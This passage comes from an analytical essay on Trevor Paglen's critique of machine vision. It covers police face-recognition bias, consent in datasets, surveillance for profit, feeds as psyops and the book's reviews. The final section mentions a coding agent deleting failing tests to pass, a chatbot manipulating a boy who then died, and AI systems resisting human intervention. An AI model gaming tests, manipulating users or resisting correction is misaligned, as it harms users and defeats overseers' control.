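If fairness research brings both rates down to 0.1 percent, 450 fewer people are falsely accused. The improved camera is no more neutral than the old one, since somebody still chose the station, the watch list and the faces it learned from, but it is much better. One system can be better than another even if neither is neutral. The bottom row is a warning to fairness researchers that more people can suffer even when the two groups are treated equally.

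In every row of the table, all 100,000 people still have their faces scanned. The table also does not show whether the watch list contains violent criminals or people who organised a strike. A defender of Paglen could add that greater accuracy makes it easier to get approval for more cameras. If the improved system scans a million people, it produces 1,000 false flags, nearly twice as many as the original. That is a good argument for limiting how many people the police may scan, but it does not make the lower error rate worthless.

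Something similar happened in London, where railway police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. It produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. This is an excellent result by the usual measure of false matches, but that measure doesn't reflect the lack of arrests.

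### Error gaps in police searches

Real gaps can be larger than the invented one. British police use a program to compare pictures of unknown people with some 19 million custody photographs, and they run about 25,000 of these searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the program on photographs of 401 volunteers, who had given informed consent and stated their own ethnicity. The program gives each stored face a similarity score, and the police see only those above a threshold.

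With the threshold at 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly returned someone 0.04 percent of the time when the subject was white, 4.0 percent when Asian and 5.5 percent when Black. For Black women the figure was 9.9 percent. At 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but the program missed about 8 percent of the people it should have found. It missed 13 percent of the Black subjects and only 2 percent of the Asian ones, so a racial gap remained. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

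Liberty Investigates reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police had known about the bias for over a year, and that forces had successfully argued against a correction because it gave them fewer potential suspects. This is better evidence for Paglen's distrust of the police than anything in ImageNet. It also undercuts his view that the bias can't be fixed, since the forces were resisting a fix that worked.

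The Home Office said in its *Summary* (2025) that it had bought a new algorithm that the police can use without significant differences between groups. In November 2026 police inspectors still found that the software wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often. Some investigators did not know that a match is a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that gaps also persist in the American government's tests of face-matching programs.

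### The women in the JAFFE photographs

Michael Lyons accused Crawford and Paglen of using people's pictures without consent, which they had condemned ImageNet and IBM for doing. In 1996 he and two colleagues in Japan had made JAFFE, a set of photographs in which ten women pose expressions such as happiness and fear. The women had agreed to their use in non-commercial scientific research. Lyons (2020) reported in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* that the women's faces had appeared without permission in the Milan exhibition and then at a Prada event in a Paris restaurant. Visitors' and press photographs spread online, and Getty Images offered for sale one that clearly showed the face of one of the women. She was "shocked and dismayed" when Lyons told her.

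In an interview that Lyons quotes, Crawford defended the exhibition by saying that anyone who recognised a face in it could have it removed. Lyons answers that consent has to come beforehand, and that IBM had made much the same offer for Diversity in Faces. He says the artists and the Fondazione Prada, which hosted the exhibition, also called it non-commercial scientific research. That is hard to accept of a ticketed show with a catalogue for sale. Crawford and Paglen had covered the faces in some of the ImageNet pictures in their own essay, so they knew how to show a label without exposing a person, even if one could argue that the public has to see such collections to judge them. After a journal reprinted the essay as *Excavating AI* (2021), the journal's editor removed one figure and replaced part of another because of copyright and consent concerns.

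Lyons also disputes the essay's accuracy. It describes JAFFE as a training set meant to teach machines to recognise emotions, and based on the belief that expressions have a fixed relationship to true feelings. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, Lyons (2021) replies that his team made the pictures to compare a mathematical model with human perception, and that other researchers later adopted them for training. A note supplied with the images warns that expressions always mix several emotions. Although Lyons is defending his own work, the documents support his account.

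His data nevertheless support Crawford and Paglen's general case. In a later study, 82 percent of Japanese participants recognised one of the poses as anger, against 34 percent of Americans, which is a problem for any company selling a universal emotion detector. Lyons also accepts their broadest conclusion, arguing that better categories will never fix the problem with surveillance because it is designed to favour the watcher over the watched. He faults the essay for spending so much effort on labels.

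### Paglen and company ethics programmes

"Excavating AI", published by the AI Now Institute at New York University, belongs to the strand of AI ethics whose proponents distrust companies' efforts to police themselves. Crawford and Paglen note that talk of fairness coincides with "strong business imperatives" to sell products that work on more people. Lyons, from outside their camp, wonders whether corporate work on bias amounts to more than "bluewashing", a term for ethical gestures with little substance.

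There is a reasonable case for these programmes. A company's staff can see its training data and correct it before a product reaches anyone, while outsiders usually can't, as Crawford and Paglen complain. A correction made for profit can still be right. IBM also published its methods and its figures on skewed collections, which gave its critics something specific to dispute, and a firm with no interest in fairness could have kept quiet. But an ethics team inside a company will rarely conclude that the company should not sell the product at all. That decision needs someone with less to lose, such as a legislature or a regulator.

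Technical fairness research is easier to defend, particularly when independent laboratories do it. Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy welcomed the National Physical Laboratory's tests of live face recognition as an answer to public calls for scrutiny, but asked for more work on transparency and accountability. Paglen wants the police to give up some uses of machine vision, and such tests can achieve this temporarily. Essex Police paused its live face recognition after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) from the ICO, the British data protection regulator.

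## Extraction, generative AI and AI safety, 2022 to 2026

Fairness tests do not measure who profits when a system works. Paglen raised that question in 2016 and answered it more fully in the 2020s. He argues that machine vision serves extraction, in which companies take data from people's lives and turn it into revenue or control, often without real consent. He thinks this business depends on software that gives each image one fixed meaning.

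### Doughnuts and drowsy drivers

Paglen told Miller that "literalness and the economics of extraction go hand in hand." As an example, he described an imaginary kitchen camera. The company behind it wants to establish that someone ate a doughnut, so that this person's health insurance premiums can go up.

Paglen's real example was trucking, where companies install a camera that faces the driver, and software flags anyone who smokes, eats, looks away from the road or seems drowsy. The driver then gets an alert or a fine, or the company contacts a supervisor. In *Trevor Paglen’s New Book Says AI Is Rewriting What Images Do*, Bury (2026) names Samsara as a supplier of such cameras. Paglen expects the same in private cars, with insurers adjusting premiums as people drive.

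In a May 2026 conversation at Tate Modern, published by Right Click Save as *Images After AI* (2026), Paglen extended his earlier point about how cheap automated looking is. He said an insurer in the 1960s could have paid someone to sit beside every driver, but it would have been ridiculously inefficient. Cheap sensors remove that obstacle. He told the podcast The Creative Process that people now in effect pay "rent" on parts of life, such as sleep, that nobody could previously charge for.

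When Ruiz (2019) suggested in *Trevor Paglen on questioning the intelligence of AI* that everyone freely hands over their data, Paglen replied that he could not do his job without a smartphone. "We don't really give our information to Facebook," he said; the platforms take it. He wanted larger regulatory structures because one person who throws away a phone changes nothing. His argument is strong for truck drivers, who may have to find another job to avoid the camera, but weaker for motorists who accept one in return for an insurance discount. Even the motorists' choice may not stay free, because if careful drivers all take the discount, the ordinary policy covers mostly riskier drivers and its price rises.

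Paglen says little about the benefits. An alert that wakes a sleeping truck driver in time protects everyone on the road. The fine and a supervisor watching the footage are still objectionable, but a law could forbid either without removing the alert.

Paglen is right that a fine requires a yes or a no, but an insurer can set a premium from a probability. Suppose software estimates a 30 percent chance that a driver is drowsy, and a drowsy trip adds an average of $10 in claims. The insurer can add $3 to the price and cover its costs over many trips without deciding whether this driver was tired. Insurers can also set prices from speed and braking, which a phone can record without taking a picture. Paglen's claim to Miller that quantification is the precondition for extraction holds up better, since a company does need a number, even if that number is only a probability.

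### Magritte's apple

Paglen calls the thinking behind such software machine realism, the assumption that each image has one fixed, measurable meaning. In *Influencing machines*, a conversation with the scholar Anthony Downey (Paglen and Downey, 2024), he says engineers assume that a picture corresponds simply to the thing it shows, and that the world divides neatly into categories whose members look alike. They conclude that a program can interpret pictures by measuring them. Paglen thinks few people who study art would accept this. He says it would be ridiculous to explain Velázquez's *Las Meninas* as a group of people in a drawing room with a dog. Machine realism also echoes "capitalist realism", the critic Mark Fisher's name for a belief system that makes alternatives to capitalism hard to imagine.

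Paglen's test case is René Magritte's 1964 painting of an apple with the words "Ceci n'est pas une pomme" ("This is not an apple"). He ran it through a classifier, which drew a green box around the fruit and labelled it an apple. In *The Treachery of Machine Realism*, Kyle Sossamon (2026) points out that such a program can only sort new pictures into the categories people used for its training pictures.

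The test is funny, but it proves less than Paglen wants it to. The program could not read the French, and most people would also say "apple" if asked which fruit Magritte had painted.

Many models of 2025 and 2026 learn from pictures paired with the text that accompanied them online, instead of from a fixed list of nouns. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each text. Training makes the two lists more similar when the picture and text belong together and less similar when they don't. Engineers then connect the picture network to a language model, which can answer questions about what the picture shows. Such a model can name Magritte, translate the sentence, explain why it is true and offer several interpretations of a yawn.

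Machine realism is therefore out of date as a description of these models. Part of it still applies, because training still treats the words that happened to appear beside a picture as the right ones, and the model still works by calculation. Paglen concedes part of the problem, telling Downey that his studio could look inside its own models of the mid-2010s, which he calls "Palaeolithic in machine learning time", but that doing the same with newer ones might take a well-funded laboratory.

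His economic argument holds up better. A haulage company can connect its cameras to a model that can discuss a driver's yawn at length, then instruct it to answer only "drowsy" or "not drowsy". The rigid meaning comes from the company's rule about fines, not from a limit of the model. A model that understands context may treat some drivers more fairly, for instance by telling a bottle of water from a phone, but it also lets the company fine drivers for behaviour that was once too ambiguous to classify.

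Paglen himself gave an example of this at Tate Modern. Neuroscientists he works with worry about a future helmet that would let workers control their computers but could also let their employer monitor their thoughts. The skull blocks most of the signal, but a language model that received only "quick fox lazy" could fill in the rest of the familiar sentence about the quick brown fox. If the helmet worked, it would extract value by guessing from context, which is the opposite of the literalness Paglen described to Miller.

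### Feeds as psychological operations

Generative AI changed Paglen's view of what surveillance is for. His earlier work dealt with cameras and software that gather information about people so that somebody can charge or police them. He told Miller that he was now asking how the same information is used to create new kinds of images for people to look at. His main answer is a three-part essay published in the journal *e-flux* in 2024, which became the longest chapter of *How to See Like a Machine*. In *Society of the Psyop, Part 1*, Paglen (2024) argues that media now measure each viewer's reactions and adapt to produce the desired ones. A psyop, or psychological operation, is a military attempt to change what a target believes or does.

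A social media feed shows someone a video, records how long they watch and whether they share it, and uses that data to choose the next video. Paglen told Meier, in *Most Art Today Is Digital Art*, that he departs here from the French theorist Guy Debord, who described a "society of the spectacle" in 1967, because systems now observe people as they look at images and change the images in response. A feed can do most of this with videos that people made, but generative AI adds an almost unlimited supply of new material.

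The feed also shows that extraction does not require literal labels. In *How to survive the age of AI, fake images and psyops*, Paglen asked Waite (2026) why anyone spends time watching 15-second clips of people eating spaghetti. The platform only has to record that the viewer kept watching, not that the clip shows spaghetti.

Paglen's historical model for the feed is Richard Doty, who ran deception operations for the US Air Force in New Mexico. Around 1980 Paul Bennewitz, a contractor who lived beside Kirtland Air Force Base, filmed strange lights there and decided they were alien craft. He had apparently stumbled on a secret NSA programme. Doty encouraged the alien story rather than denying it, and sent Bennewitz forged documents through William Moore, a UFO writer who also reported back on Bennewitz's reactions. The Air Force later put old equipment on a remote mesa so that Bennewitz,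 an amateur pilot, would take it for an alien base. By 1988 Bennewitz was in hospital with a mental breakdown.

Two rules in the army's deception manual fit the case. It is easier to strengthen a belief than to change one, and the deceiver needs feedback. Paglen's claim is that platforms now follow both rules automatically and cheaply. Paglen (2024), in *Society of the Psyop, Part 3*, contrasts them with a CIA operation of the 1960s that needed a submarine, a destroyer and teams of specialists to put a ghost plane on Cuban radar. (He sets the scene in the middle of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and admits in a footnote that the telling is slightly fictionalised and the real timing unknown.)

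The comparison is good on technique but weaker on purpose and effect. Doty wanted Bennewitz to believe a particular falsehood, whereas a feed can earn money from attention whatever its viewers believe. Paglen told Waite that he doubts whoever builds TikTok's algorithm consults the army manual. Bennewitz was also already convinced about aliens, and several people manipulated him for years. His breakdown is therefore poor evidence of how an automated feed affects an ordinary viewer, since the feed can be cheap and widespread but much less powerful.

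Paglen thinks that generated pictures have also changed how people look at photographs. Early in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, he noticed while reading X that he now assumed everything was fake and searched for what was real, instead of looking for fakes to discard. He calls this the indexical flip, from "index", the term for an image that records what was in front of the camera. He fears that photographs like those of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison would no longer establish that something happened. His experience on one website does not show that the public has made the same switch, but Manisha Ganguly, the investigative journalist who interviewed him at Tate Modern, meets people who dismiss well-documented war crimes by saying they don't believe the pictures. She added that authentic videos from the Syrian war had not brought accountability either, so fake images can't fully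 explain the lack of it.

### Tobacco and the limits of art

Paglen's most practical proposal, made at Tate Modern, was to treat social media feeds like the tobacco industry, as a matter of "cognitive and perceptual health". Governments reduced smoking with taxes, age limits and advertising bans, none of which relied on each smoker's willpower. He told Bauman (2024), in *Trevor Paglen on Technological Points of View*, that companies will not build tools that undercut their own business unless regulation seriously threatens them, and cited Instagram's new controls for young users. The analogy has limits, because feeds also carry news and political speech, and a tax or ban that is harmless for cigarettes could become censorship when applied to them. Rules on design, such as limits on autoplay or on tracking children, avoid most of that risk.

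He expects much less from art. When Waite asked whether artists could intervene in these systems and make meaningful change, Paglen said "No." He added that people can learn to spot the techniques used against them, but two weeks earlier he had doubted that this would work. A friend of his believes that cataloguing the platforms' tricks is the way forward, while Paglen thinks instinct overrides reason whenever the two conflict. He has therefore recommended a defence he does not expect to work, so the case for regulation matters more to his argument than he tends to acknowledge.

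### The reception of *How to See Like a Machine*

The lack of remedies is one of the main complaints about the book, which collects six essays from about a decade. In a review that shares the book's title, *How to See Like a Machine*, Dillon (2026) finds the arguments at times "thin, repetitive, or contradictory" and notes that Paglen offers few alternatives. Dillon gives a good example of a contradiction. Paglen insists that the old tools for interpreting pictures no longer work, but he also says that machine images act on people much as icons and talismans did. Scholars have long studied these, so some of the old tools ought to be useful.

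Parts of the psyop essays are also thin. In *Society of the Psyop, Part 2* (2024), Paglen says the CIA could reprogram a mind like a computer or implant and delete memories. His evidence is mostly about electrodes in brains, and none of it comes close to implanting a memory. The CIA paid Woody Bledsoe, the facial recognition pioneer, for experiments on steering rats and burros by remote control, and a Yale scientist made people's hands move by stimulating the brain. Paglen admits that nobody knows whether Bledsoe's method was ever tried on humans, or how well it worked.

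Other reviewers were much warmer. Hackworth (2026), in *Artist Trevor Paglen’s new book offers timely take on technology’s hijacking*, concedes that the thesis may sound exaggerated but finds it "grimly irrefutable" by the end. Bury praises the clear prose but observes that most of the book repackages earlier articles and talks. The Brooklyn Rail's *Trevor Paglen’s How to See Like a Machine* (2026) praises the research but says that the essays sometimes get lost in it, and that Paglen admits in his introduction that some examples are out of date. Collector Daily's *Trevor Paglen, How to See Like a Machine* calls the book essential reading, but is more hopeful than Paglen that photographs will keep some value as evidence.

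The two camps mostly agree that the book gives readers a memorable way to ask what an image does, as well as what it depicts. They disagree about whether a striking question and a strange history amount to an argument, and Dillon has the better case on the psyop material.

### Paglen and AI safety

In the essays and interviews consulted, Paglen makes no argument about superintelligence, alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) or loss of human control over AI. He comes closest in two asides in the last psyop essay. He mocks the "sparks of AGI" (human-level general intelligence) that "otherwise reasonable researchers" thought they saw in a chatbot. He also lists "the singularity" (runaway machine progress) alongside space lasers and dog-eating aliens. Domus interprets one of his cloud photographs as a warning against mistaking AI for superior intelligence, but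 the wording is the magazine's.

Paglen's asides rest on an argument about ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It turned users' statements into questions, as a therapist might, and some users believed it understood them even after Weizenbaum had explained the trick. Paglen concludes that people attribute intentions to anything that produces meaningful sentences. He is right, and this is a good reason to distrust a chatbot's account of its own feelings, but we can learn little from it about what a program can do. Current models can write software and operate computers, which ELIZA could not, and a program that does those things can cause damage whether or not anything in it resembles a mind.

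Much AI safety work is about whether a system does what its makers intend. The notes for an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, include questions about how "superficial helpfulness" differs from unintended motivations deeper in a model, and whether AI systems might resist human intervention. Paglen instead asks who builds a system, for whose benefit and at whose expense, as he told Catricalà in *How Trevor Paglen Sees the World* (2022). He told Bauman that computer vision products are designed to "maximize the power of the people creating and deploying those systems". A truck camera that reports every yawn as the company specified has no alignment problem, but Paglen objects to it because it does what the company wants.

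More reliable control could worsen the problem he describes, since an obedient system gives a bad owner more power. Some safety advocates share this worry. In another Clearer Thinking interview, Malo Bourgon describes concentrated power as a concern separate from the existential risks he spends much of his time on.

The two sides also share a concern about manipulation, especially by chatbots. Paglen compares an emotionally engaging chatbot to a coin that the magician John Mulholland designed for the CIA, an ordinary-looking silver dollar with a poisoned needle inside. In his comparison, the friendly voice that praises the user is the coin, and the machine behind it is the needle. He believes that "chatbot psychosis", in which users lose touch with reality, is more common than people admit, though he gives no figures. He also cites the case of a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself after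 a chatbot playing his lover urged him to "come home".

That death is hard to explain by saying that AI systems serve their owners. A company may want users to form attachments to its chatbot, but it gains nothing from a child's death. Safety researchers would find the problem familiar. Developers train a system towards something they can measure, such as time spent chatting, and it produces behaviour they never wanted. Paglen's question about profit helps explain why a company chose that target, but not how to find the dangerous behaviour before a user does.

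A 2026 missile strike exposes a similar gap. In the early hours of the war, the missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed children. The building had once belonged to the naval installation next door, and Sossamon reports that the targeting data apparently still classed it as military. Sossamon treats this as the most lethal form of machine realism, and a wrong label does seem to have been decisive. But bombing a school by mistake did not serve the owners of the targeting system, so asking who benefits does not explain the error. The program was not pursuing a goal of its own either, since the record was old and people carried out the strike.

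Paglen says even less about software that works around its instructions. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests may delete the tests that fail, which defeats its developers' purpose. In the catastrophe he described to Catricalà, climate crisis, fascism and predatory technologies reinforce one another, but people control the technology throughout. The e-flux editors (2026), introducing an issue to which he contributed, ask whether fears of rebellious machines such as Skynet distract from AI's present role in government and war. They might, but the remedies Paglen favours also depend on controlling AI systems. A regulator can order a company to stop its chatbot from manipulating children, but the order will protect them only if the company can make the chatbot comply.
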